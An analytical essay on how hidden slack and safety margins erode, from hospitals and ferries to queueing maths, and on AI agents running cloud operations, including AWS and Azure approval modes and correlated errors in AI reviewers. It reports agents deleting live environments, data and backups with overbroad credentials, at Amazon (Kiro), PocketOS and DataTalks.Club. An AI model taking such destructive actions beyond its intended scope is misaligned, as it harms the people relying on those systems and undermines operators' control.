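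Suppose a hospital's technicians test the emergency generator every week, then switch to once a month after managers cut overtime. This saves money and effort, and the hospital runs as before because the mains supply rarely fails. Rasmussen saw a basic weakness in systems with several layers of protection. Breaching one layer has no immediate, visible effect, so the layers tend to decay under cost pressure. Whether one person's shortcut is dangerous also depends on other people's shortcuts, which that person usually cannot see.

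Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes added equipment, excess truck loads and passengers, time pressure on the crew, and the ship's transfer to Zeebrugge, where it had to dock differently. People in separate departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep costs down. Rasmussen argued that in cases like this, preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until another mistake set it off.

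The model is easier to use for explaining accidents than for predicting them. An investigator can nearly always find earlier decisions that saved money and reduced protection, but companies that never have an accident make such decisions too.

### How safety margins creep outward

Nobody knows exactly where the third boundary lies until an accident happens. Organizations therefore set a margin, a limit they try not to cross and hope is well short of the real boundary. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) added this margin to the model and described how it moves inward suddenly after a painful, well-publicized accident and outward gradually during long quiet periods.

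Slack begins to erode when people cross a safety margin, deliberately or by mistake, and nothing bad happens. For example, a power company may require two technicians for a certain repair. When one is ill, the other does the job alone without trouble. After this happens a few times, one technician becomes the normal crew, and later exceptions reduce the margin further.

A lack of accidents is weak evidence that sending one technician instead of two is safe. Suppose someone dies in one of every 100,000 repairs with two technicians and one of every 10,000 with one. If the company does 500 of these repairs a year with one technician, the chance of a year without a death is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Although the risk has risen tenfold, the company will most likely go years without a death that would reveal it.

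*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the same process with a hypothetical airport. Its operators relax the limits on an automated guidance system to fit more aircraft onto a runway in clear weather. These limits were part of the argument that the system was safe enough to use. Traffic improves and no accident follows, so the operators do not see the change as a violation and go on to relax other limits.

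Organizations can resist the drift. Cook and Rasmussen write that high-reliability organizations keep their margins relatively fixed and share an accurate idea of how close to the limit they are working. Their examples are commercial aviation and nuclear power, and they note that regulators usually watch such industries closely. Aviation maintains its margins even though it also faces strong cost pressure.

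### A hospital "goes solid"

Cook and Rasmussen took the phrase "going solid" from nuclear power slang. A boiler is manageable while it contains both water and steam. If water fills it completely, it suddenly behaves differently and becomes hard to control. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to avoid a similar condition.

A hospital goes solid when all its units are full. Cook and Rasmussen describe one in a large American city where an operation was ending and a nurse called the recovery room to say that the patient was coming. There was no space:

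- The patient in the operating theater needed a recovery place.
- A patient who should have been in intensive care was occupying that place.
- The intensive care bed held a patient who was well enough for an ordinary ward.
- The ward bed held a patient who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

A late car had stopped an operating theater because there was no spare bed anywhere in the chain. On an ordinary day, the delay would have mattered only to the man waiting for the car. Intensive care and the wards had been full for several weeks, and staff had been matching each new operation to a discharge they expected later. The hospital stayed this full, or "solid", for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen do not report harm to any of these four patients. They also describe an operation that staff cancelled after the patient was already under anesthesia, because someone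 in intensive care had got worse and still needed the bed.

Staff in a full hospital have good reasons to hide slack. A unit may delay an admission by claiming that a bed is "being cleaned". A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care after they are ready to leave, until the doctor's next surgical patient can take the bed. Like the private stockpiles in Friedberg's factories, these beds help the people who control them, but they also keep the rest of the hospital full.

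Managers may have little reason to end the shortage. A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so its finances can improve as long as it avoids expensive failures.

### Information technology and stretched systems

Cook and Rasmussen doubted that new technology would restore the lost margin. They cited what they called Hirschhorn's law of stretched systems, that "every system always operates at its capacity". When an improvement creates room, people use it to do more. Suppose new software lets a hospital discharge patients two hours earlier. The hospital could keep the freed beds empty for emergencies, but it is more likely to schedule extra operations. It then treats more patients but has no more slack than before.

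Many organizations keep reserves, so the law is too strong if taken literally. It is more useful as a warning against counting an efficiency gain as a safety gain before seeing how managers use the gain.

Cook and Rasmussen also called information technology "a potent form of coupling". Units that share a computer system also share its failures, and a change in one place can affect the others at once. The CrowdStrike update is a later and much larger example. Technology can also restrict how staff respond to trouble, as Cook and Rasmussen say some barcode systems for giving medicines did. They supported this argument with a few cases but did not measure how often new systems made hospitals less safe. They wanted hospitals to introduce such systems as cautiously as airlines do.

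### The mathematics of lost spare capacity

Queueing theory shows why a system can seem fine as it gets busier and then deteriorate quickly. The simplest case has one server, such as a technician who handles repair requests one at a time. Utilization, *u*, is the share of time the technician is busy. *S* is the average length of a job, *W* is the average wait before a job starts, and *a* is the average number of requests that arrive per hour.

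Each request spends *W* + *S* hours in the system, so on average there are *a* × (*W* + *S*) requests in it. A new request must wait for all of these, and each takes *S* hours on average:

W = a × (W + S) × S

Because *a* × *S* is the technician's utilization, this becomes *W* = *u* × (*W* + *S*). Solving for *W* gives

mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × mean job time

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that the technician takes requests in order and never speeds up, and that job lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. Utilization must stay below 100 percent long enough for the average to stabilize.

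The table gives the mean wait as a multiple of the mean job time. Its last column uses the equivalent formula for ten technicians who share one queue.

| Utilization | One technician | Ten technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 1.65 |

Increasing the share of one technician's time spent on jobs from 70 to 75 percent adds less than the length of one job to the wait, but increasing it from 90 to 95 percent adds the length of ten jobs, even though the extra work done is the same. A manager would therefore be wrong to expect the next cut to be harmless because the first few were.

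Ten technicians keep waits much shorter because any of them can take the next job. A hospital's many beds help less because they are not interchangeable. The patient in the operating theater needed a particular kind of bed. Each kind had its own smaller queue, and a delay in one queue held up the next.

The same expression describes recovery from an outage, without any assumptions about randomness. If a team stops for one day, *u* days of work pile up. Once it restarts, it can spend only 1 − *u* of each day on the backlog, so it needs *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) days to catch up. That is 2.3 days at 70 percent utilization, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent, and the team has no spare time for a second problem until it catches up.

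### Why hidden slack is easy to cut

The cost of slack appears in the accounts every month, but its benefit is visible only when something goes wrong. Suppose a spare night engineer costs $100,000 a year, and each year has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cost $2 million without that engineer. The post saves $200,000 a year on average, twice its cost. But a manager who abolishes it has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of going three years without such a fault. The manager will probably report savings of $300,000 and no harm, and may have moved to another job before a fault occurs.

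This problem affects all slack, but designed slack has a written purpose. If a regulation requires a second pump, someone will object when an accountant proposes removing it. For hidden slack, nobody has estimated the 10 percent or the $2 million. The engineer's job description may mention only routine reports, which someone else could write.

The engineer's post may be cut even after they notice an odd reading and prevent a failure. The records may show only a quiet night, and colleagues who do hear about it may call it luck. For example, it is easy to remember Maersk's surviving server as pure luck and forget the people who searched for it.

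Slack sometimes survives because it is hidden, since managers cannot cut a stockpile they don't know about. It is most exposed when managers can see its cost, such as a salary, a storage bill or a long shift handover, but not its benefit. A company that uses AI agents to look for savings could find more slack of this kind.

### Lean production's case against slack

Lean production, a style of management that grew out of Toyota's factories, treats much slack as waste. Its supporters make a serious safety argument that slack hides faults. Suppose one machine makes parts for another, which uses 200 a day, and there are 1,000 parts in stock between them. If the first machine starts making bad parts, the second may not receive one for five days, and by then there are 1,000 bad parts to throw away. With a stock of 20, workers discover the fault in less than an hour of an eight-hour day, and they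 have to fix it because the line has stopped.

Marley and Ward (2013), in *Lean management as a countermeasure for "Normal" disruptions*, write that lean firms have fewer disruptions, and explain this with Perrow's theory of coupling and complexity. Cutting stock tightens the coupling between parts of a factory, which should make it more fragile. But lean firms also standardize work and use visual signals that make problems easier to see. Marley and Ward conclude that lean management works by overcoming complexity.

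According to queueing theory, work needs less slack when it is more regular. If every job takes exactly the same time, the mean wait for a single technician is half what it would be with highly variable jobs and the same workload. A technician with identical jobs can therefore be busy 90 percent of the time and keep people waiting no longer than one with highly variable jobs who is busy 82 percent of the time.

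Rasmussen agreed with more of the lean argument than his model might suggest. His point that a breached layer of protection goes unnoticed amounts to the lean claim that slack hides faults. He also thought that widening a safety margin might achieve little, because people adapt to it and use it up. He suggested that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that decays unpredictably.

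The lean argument works best for faults that are frequent and do little damage. A factory can stop its line ten times in a month, learn something each time and lose a few hours' production, but a hospital cannot learn how many intensive care beds it needs by running out during an epidemic. Standard procedures also do little to make storms or cyberattacks more regular. Even the lean approach needs some slack, because someone must have time to fix each fault once it is found.

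Tarcisio Saurin has tried to reconcile the two views. His *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack* (2017) compares lean production with complexity science on eleven criteria. He warns that cutting waste can remove slack that a complex project needs to handle surprises, and that lean has no solid theory of how much slack to keep. Lean also deals mainly with time and stock, which leaves out resources such as skills. In *Slack in Construction*, Formoso, Tommelein and colleagues (2021) argue that managers should ask which combination of buffers they need, not whether to have any. They also propose a place for slack within lean.

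*Slack in production planning and control* (Fireman, Saurin and colleagues, 2023) studied two building projects that used the Last Planner System, a lean method in which the people closest to the work help plan it. The paper argues that standard advice on buffers ignores how people use them. For example, a spare day in a schedule helps only if someone notices a delay and rearranges the work.

Saurin's compromise is sensible, but it is easier to apply to slack that managers know about. To keep useful slack and remove waste, managers must tell the two apart, which is difficult because an old server that will be needed in a future failure looks the same as one that will never be needed.

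### Simulations of drift

*Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) uses a computer model to study how safety erodes under pressure. In the simulated organization, following safety rules takes time, so staff skip some of them to catch up when work piles up. When incidents become too frequent, managers enforce the rules again.

In one test, new work rose permanently by 5 percent. When only fear of injury kept staff from cutting corners, incidents settled at a higher rate. When managers also enforced the rules, incidents returned almost to their earlier rate, and the organization hired more people because it could no longer absorb the extra work by cutting corners.

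In the next test, the workload varied at random around the same average, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. This time, enforcement failed. Little changed for about 20 months, until a chance rise in the backlog started a slow decline in safety. Staff skipped steps during busy periods, so jobs took less time. The organization then adjusted its staffing to the shorter times, which left too few people to do the jobs properly when the workload returned to normal. The permanent rise had made it clear that the organization needed more staff, but each small swing passed before anyone responded.

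This result partly supports lean's preference for steady workloads, but it also shows why staffing should not be based on how fast people work under pressure. Lyneis and Madnick cite evidence of a similar process outside their model. In a call center that Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman studied, service standards and capacity fell along with the average time per call.

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (2024) adds a regulator. In this model, years without a disaster make the regulator trust the company more, and the two cooperate in relaxing protections. Meanwhile, the company's own operations become less safe as it pursues productivity. A disaster happens when its likelihood rises above the remaining capacity to prevent one:

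disaster size = (likelihood − prevention capacity) × impact factor, or zero if capacity is larger

According to *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, whistleblowers speak up around month 52 of the ten-year simulation, and the disaster follows around month 63. A disaster still occurred in all 24 runs that raised or lowered one of the 12 most influential settings by 10 percent, though its timing and size varied. Larger changes could prevent it. For example, cutting the normal level of cooperation between company and regulator from 0.5 to 0.3 or less prevented a disaster during the ten years.

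These 24 runs show that gradual erosion can end in a sudden disaster without anyone intending harm, but not that real companies are bound to have disasters. The researchers chose the settings partly to imitate the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, and a model built to reproduce that accident will tend to produce one. In that crash, a jackscrew in the aircraft's tail failed. The manufacturer had originally recommended lubricating it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but a succession of committees had allowed longer intervals.

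Testing such models against real operations is difficult, especially in software. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many useful measurements are shares of a total, such as the share of a team's effort spent on repairs. If one share falls, another must rise, so ordinary monitoring tools can flag a harmless change in priorities as growing danger. Software systems also change so often that a model of normal behavior may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

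## What changes when AI agents run operations

An AI agent that only gives advice leaves the last step to a person, who may notice that the advice is wrong. An agent with authority to act can proceed without that person. Two large cloud companies publish rules on what their agents may do, and in 2026 one of them began allowing its agent to act instead of only giving advice.

### From advice to authority

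Amazon Web Services sells an agent that investigates faults in customers' systems. In late 2025, AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions, so it could diagnose faults but not change anything. On August 25, 2026, the agent gained the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026) tested this ability that week and described its limits in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer sets the maximum permissions the agent can have, and AWS's ready-made setting allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. Within those limits, a person must approve each change, and the agent gets temporary credentials that cover only that change. It does not delete servers, databases or storage even if the person approves.

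Takayama broke a test network in two ways. The agent proposed a repair for each fault and carried out one after Takayama approved it. It could not carry out the other, restoring a firewall rule, because that action was not on AWS's list of supported changes. As of December 2026, AWS still tells customers that "nothing runs until you approve".

Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud choose how its agent handles changes to their infrastructure. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. Microsoft still recommends Review for incidents in live systems. It also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous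 for the kinds of action the customer always approves.

A few weeks of approvals are weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent proposes 30 restarts in a month and is wrong once in 50 times on average, it has a 55 percent chance (0.98³⁰) of getting all 30 right. The approval record also looks the same whether the administrator examined each proposal or approved it without reading.

These documents show how much authority customers can give an agent, but not how many customers do so. They also cover only cloud services. In other sectors, an agent might just suggest which breaker to open, which telephone traffic to reroute or which ward should take a patient, or it might have the authority to carry out these decisions itself. Cloud companies' rules don't show how often power companies, telephone companies or hospitals have given agents that authority, so applying the cloud evidence to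 them is an inference.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's engineers have given agents more freedom than AWS gives the agent it offers customers. In mid-December 2025, they let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to an AWS system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Decoder's summary of the same report adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

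Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

Both accounts of the cause can be true, because someone gave Kiro too much access and Kiro used it to delete something. The missing approval was a form of slack, whoever was to blame. The incident led Amazon to add a human check by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

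A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that Amazon deleted the mention of AI-assisted changes before the meeting (Fortune, 2026).

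Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer who read the wiki directly might have noticed its age, and a colleague might have known that the page was wrong. An agent that summarizes a source can leave out details that would make a reader doubt it.

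Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. However, NDTV reports, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, that the company began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Both accounts can be true if the rules applied to all changes to those systems, with or without AI.

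In November 2026, Amazon revised its software engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). The revision may reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake, but it does not add a new check.

### Six routes to less slack

Agents could remove slack in at least six ways. In the table, "observed" means an agent has removed or bypassed this kind of slack in a documented case. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from tests, older automation or related trends, and "untested" means the argument is plausible but there is little evidence either way.

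| Route | Slack at risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less time between decision and effect | Time to notice and stop a mistake | Observed |
| One credential for live systems and backups | Copies that survive a bad command | Observed |
| Deletion of things that look idle or duplicate | Leftover copies and spare machines | Inferred |
| Fewer people who know the system | Skilled staff | Inferred |
| AI reviewers that share errors | Independent checks | Inferred |
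| Support desks with no discretion | Vendor help | Untested |

### Less time to step in

The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data in nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene. People can destroy data just as fast, as GitLab's engineer did. What sets agents apart is how many commands they can issue before anyone reacts:

commands before anyone reacts = reaction time ÷ time between commands

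Suppose an alarm sounds five minutes after the first mistake and an engineer needs ten more minutes to find the cause. In those 15 minutes, a person issuing a command every three minutes will have issued five, while an agent issuing one every five seconds will have issued 180, and the engineer may have to undo all of them.

Requiring a person to approve each command restores the lost time, but this helps only if the person uses it to think. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a small local news site, reports that Amazon's top security engineer has said human approval of AI decisions breaks down with repetition. The nurses who signed for checks they had not made are better evidence of this.

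Speed also helps with repairs. AWS says its agent cuts the time to resolve incidents from hours to minutes. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even partly right, one agent's faster repairs could make up for some of the time that another agent had removed.

### When automated systems interfere with each other

Fast systems can also undo each other's work before anyone sees what is happening. The AWS outage of October 2025 and the aviation events described below show how this can happen between automated systems, though neither involved AI agents.

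At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find each other's addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and put the lists into effect. That night, two of the Enactors collided:

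1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's cleanup deleted the old list, although DynamoDB was now using it.

This left the directory entry empty, and none of the Enactors could repair it. Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the entry by hand at 2:25 a.m. AWS had installed three Enactors to make the service more reliable, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them, much as Perrow's theory would predict.

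The recovery caused new problems. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work waiting that it stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several fixes before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Elsewhere, automatic health checks kept taking healthy equipment out of service until engineers switched off the automatic failover. At each point, the recovery depended on people who understood the system well enough to override it without instructions. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

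Aviation has a longer record of such problems. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered the crews. David Woods, a resilience engineering researcher at Ohio State University, lists their findings in a set of slides (Woods, 2025, in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*). Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled a crew's attempts to fix a problem. One system could also hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. In some cases, hidden connections made backups behave like a single point of failure.

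Crews were central to resolving these problems, usually by changing which automated systems were on and what each one controlled. They often had trouble telling which system was in control. Rayo and colleagues chose events in which something had gone wrong, so their study cannot show how often automation prevents trouble.

Woods applies these lessons to AI agents and warns of systems that act correctly for the situation they assume they are in, but are actually in a different one. Both of the deletions at small companies fit this description. The agent at DataTalks.Club worked from an old list of resources, and the agent at PocketOS apparently assumed that its command would affect only a test system.

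SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), by an executive at the network equipment company Cisco, describes a hypothetical case in which three agents respond to a slow database. One adds capacity, another removes it to save money, and a third sends more traffic to the database, which goes down within two minutes. The executive runs a business unit that covers assurance, the field he says must change. He describes the AWS outage as two systems "each working correctly", but AWS attributes it to a latent defect.

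Agents might interfere with each other less than older automation does. Before removing unused capacity, an agent could read the log to learn why someone added it, which a script cannot do. Whether agents do this reliably under pressure is an open question.

### One credential for everything

An agent often works with the permissions of the person who started it. If those permissions cover both the live system and its backups, the agent can destroy both. PocketOS's agent did this with a token meant for another task, and Kiro reportedly had its engineers' full permissions. In the earlier model of managed copies, the chance that the agent issues a destructive command adds to *r*, the risk that extra copies under the same authority cannot reduce.

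Tools differ in how tightly they limit this risk. Microsoft says its agent can carry out any action available through Azure's command-line tool, which covers every type of resource. Customers can restrict the agent's permissions, but they have to choose to. AWS's agent cannot delete resources even if its permissions and its operator would allow it. An agent can therefore also add protection, since an engineer who used this one instead of typing commands would have less power to destroy data.

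The documented backup losses happened at small companies. Larger operators are more likely to keep backups under a separate account, but the reports about Kiro suggest that even a company with strong engineering can give an agent too much access.

### Deleting what looks unused

An agent told to free storage could mistake leftover copies for waste, as a person might, but the agent can search far more files. In the AWS outage, a cleanup program following a simple rule deleted a list of addresses because of its age, even though the list was in use.

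At DataTalks.Club, an agent that was supposed to delete duplicates deleted the originals. Customers notice quickly when a live system disappears, but a similar mistake can delete a leftover backup without triggering any alarm, and nobody finds out until someone needs it. Such losses are hard to observe even if they are common, so a lack of reported cases doesn't show that they are rare.

Agents could also handle leftover resources more carefully than people do. Before deleting an old disk, an agent could look up who created it, check whether a newer copy works and ask the owner. A busy engineer seldom has time to do this for every disk. An agent's behavior will depend on whether its instructions prioritize freeing space or checking carefully.

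### Fewer people who know the system

Engineers learn how a system works by changing it, repairing it and reading each other's changes. If agents do more of this work, fewer people may know the system well enough to restore it when it fails, as AWS's engineers had to. The evidence on skill loss suggests one way this could happen, as people forget what they once knew. Agents could also reduce the number of people who ever learn the system.

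Reviewers learn from the code they read as well as catching errors in it, so code review is one place to look for the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review of code changes from early 2024, before agents were in use, to a point when 17 percent of changes showed traces of AI. Reviewers still looked at about 80 percent of the changes without those traces, but they wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines on changes with or without them. Reviewers may be reading less closely. They may also have less to say if automated tools catch small faults first, so fewer comments do not prove that they understand less.

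*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of accepted changes made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Projects also accepted AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had written little of the project's code. For changes made without AI, newcomers waited longer than core members. A new contributor's AI-assisted change can therefore enter a project without any experienced person discussing it.

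Engineers describe the same trend. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan also cites a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30 percent of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. If that is typical, agents are taking up the time of the people whose spare attention is most useful in an emergency.

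Companies might hire fewer beginners if agents can do the routine tasks that beginners usually learn from, but the resulting shortage of experts would take years to appear. If an engineer needs five years to learn a system, a company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 won't have fewer experts as a result until 2031. It can't fix the shortage quickly then, because new beginners will also need five years to learn the system.

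### When AI reviews AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target only in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

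The number of changes tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to read. The company used AI reviewers to handle most of the extra work.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, when it should have risen if human review had been preventing many mistakes. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are the best evidence against the view that agents erode slack. They suggest that much of the lost review had little value, like the primed double checks in hospitals, or that AI review caught the mistakes human reviewers would have caught.

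The result has limits, several of which He and colleagues point out. Many defects and outages don't lead to a reversal, and people may have given AI the safer tasks. Even if the share of changes reversed stays the same, three times as many changes means three times as many for staff to reverse. The study is also too small to measure rare disasters. If human reviewers used to stop one disastrous error in every 100,000 changes, the whole study would contain about two such errors, too few to show whether weaker human review let more of them through.

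An AI reviewer helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the AI that wrote the change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of existing answers, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options apiece. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

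Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In the first set of questions, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although neither company had disclosed a connection between them, so a customer who bought both would have gained almost no independence. Kim and colleagues also describe a study by Goel and colleagues from the same year, which used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

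Later work has found much the same with newer models and other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI built for grading made errors in the same places. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

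Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges, which resemble reviewers more closely. Each judge picked the better of two responses. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on the main test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were unrelated. Smaller, freely available models were right about 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

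These figures give a rough idea of what a second AI reviewer adds. Let *p* and *q* be the two models' error rates and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. For a choice between two options,

both wrong = p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose a change goes ahead if both models agree and goes to a person if they disagree. The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 decisions, with error rates of 8 percent for a leading model and 34 percent for a smaller one.

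| Pair of models | Wrong decisions that go ahead | Decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, if errors were unrelated | 64 | 1,472 |
| Two leading models, *ρ* = 0.56 | 476 | 648 |
| One leading and one smaller model, *ρ* = 0.07 | 362 | 3,476 |

One leading model alone would let through 800 wrong decisions. A second leading model stops about 40 percent of them, but would stop 92 percent if the two models' errors were unrelated. This corresponds to a *b* of nearly 0.6 in the beta-factor model, about twice the figure for experienced nurses, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The smaller model stops more errors than the second leading one because it makes different mistakes. However, it also flags so many decisions that people would have to review a third of the total, and they might soon start approving them without reading them.

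Hossain and colleagues did not identify why leading models share errors. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models all appear wrong on the same items. Their tests also involved choosing between written responses, not checking commands on a live system. The shared errors are well established on tests, and companies have clearly replaced some human review with AI, but it is an inference that this combination lets serious operational mistakes through.

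AI reviewers have advantages that these numbers leave out. They read every line at any hour, and fear of contradicting a senior colleague doesn't hold them back. A reviewing model may also share fewer errors with the model that wrote a change if it checks different evidence. For example, it could check how the system behaves after the change, which is much like how Andres Freund found the xz backdoor.

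### Support desks without discretion

DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back because people at their vendors looked for copies that the customers could not see. A vendor could give this work to an AI agent that follows written policy. If the policy says that deleting a volume deletes its backups, the agent would close the request. It would have no reason to phone an internal team or check for an old snapshot that had survived.

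Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing how human and AI support desks handle requests outside the rules. But older software has blocked customers when a person on the phone could have made an exception. In the first three hours of the October 2025 outage, AWS's customers could not open or update support cases. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but a program that looked up customers' accounts returned invalid data. AWS had planned for the program to fail to respond, but not for this, so the site turned legitimate customers away.

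Agents could also let vendors help more customers. Human rescues are limited mainly by the number of cases that skilled staff can handle, and software can work on 2,000 at once. AWS's agent can already open a support case and pass on the details of its investigation, which would have saved DataTalks.Club's owner some time at midnight. But faster handling recovers data only if the vendor lets the agent search internal copies and restore them. A vendor might hesitate to allow that because the agent might give a customer's data to an impostor.

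## Measuring slack and rebuilding it

Companies can look for hidden slack before a budget cut or an AI agent removes it. They can review past incidents, remove something on purpose to see what happens, or restore a backup as a test. None of these methods finds all of it. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system's ability to recover becomes visible only after something has failed, and that engineers have no agreed way to measure it.

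### Asking what limited the harm

Most incident reviews record what went wrong, and Google's template also has a heading for "Where we got lucky". *Example Postmortem* fills in the template for an invented 66-minute outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. News of a lost sonnet prompts many searches for a word the index lacks, and the failed searches crash the servers. Under the "lucky" heading, staff note that they could add the missing word because a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the sonnet.

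Other companies ask similar questions. Surfing Complexity's *OOPS writeups* (2021) describes a Netflix template with a section called "Mitigators". Hosted Graphite's *Our incident postmortem template* asks which circumstances kept an incident from being much worse, and argues that these circumstances teach staff at least as much as the system's weaknesses do.

To find slack this way, staff can:

1. Write a timeline of the incident.
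2. Mark each point where the harm stopped growing, and name the person, copy or other resource that stopped it.
3. Ask who controls that resource, whether anyone decided to put it there, and whether it would be there next time.
4. Give the resource an owner, replace it with something more dependable, or record that they are relying on chance.

Google's example mostly omits the last step. None of its nine follow-up tasks ensures that staff can find a copy of the next new text, but one schedules a similar failure for the company's next disaster recovery test because staff were out of practice.

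An incident review finds only slack that somebody used during the incident. In *Resilience in Action*, Gallego, a software engineer, describes a colleague who answered customers' requests so quickly that nobody saw a weakness or had an incident to review until the colleague went on leave and the requests went unanswered. Reviews also depend on honesty, and Google's *Postmortem Culture* warns that people hide problems when they fear punishment.

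### Removing something on purpose

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes chaos engineering as deliberately causing failures to check that safeguards work in practice. The best-known tool, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. The same method works for people and whole systems. A hospital ward can spend an hour on paper charts, or a team can work through a practice fault without its most experienced engineer.

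Before the drill, staff write down what they expect to happen and the point at which they will stop. They then take the resource away, record who or what takes over, and put it back. If work slows, the missing resource was doing more than the records showed. If nothing changes, it may be surplus, or another undocumented resource may have replaced it. For example, if staff quietly phone the absent engineer, the drill has not shown that they can manage alone.

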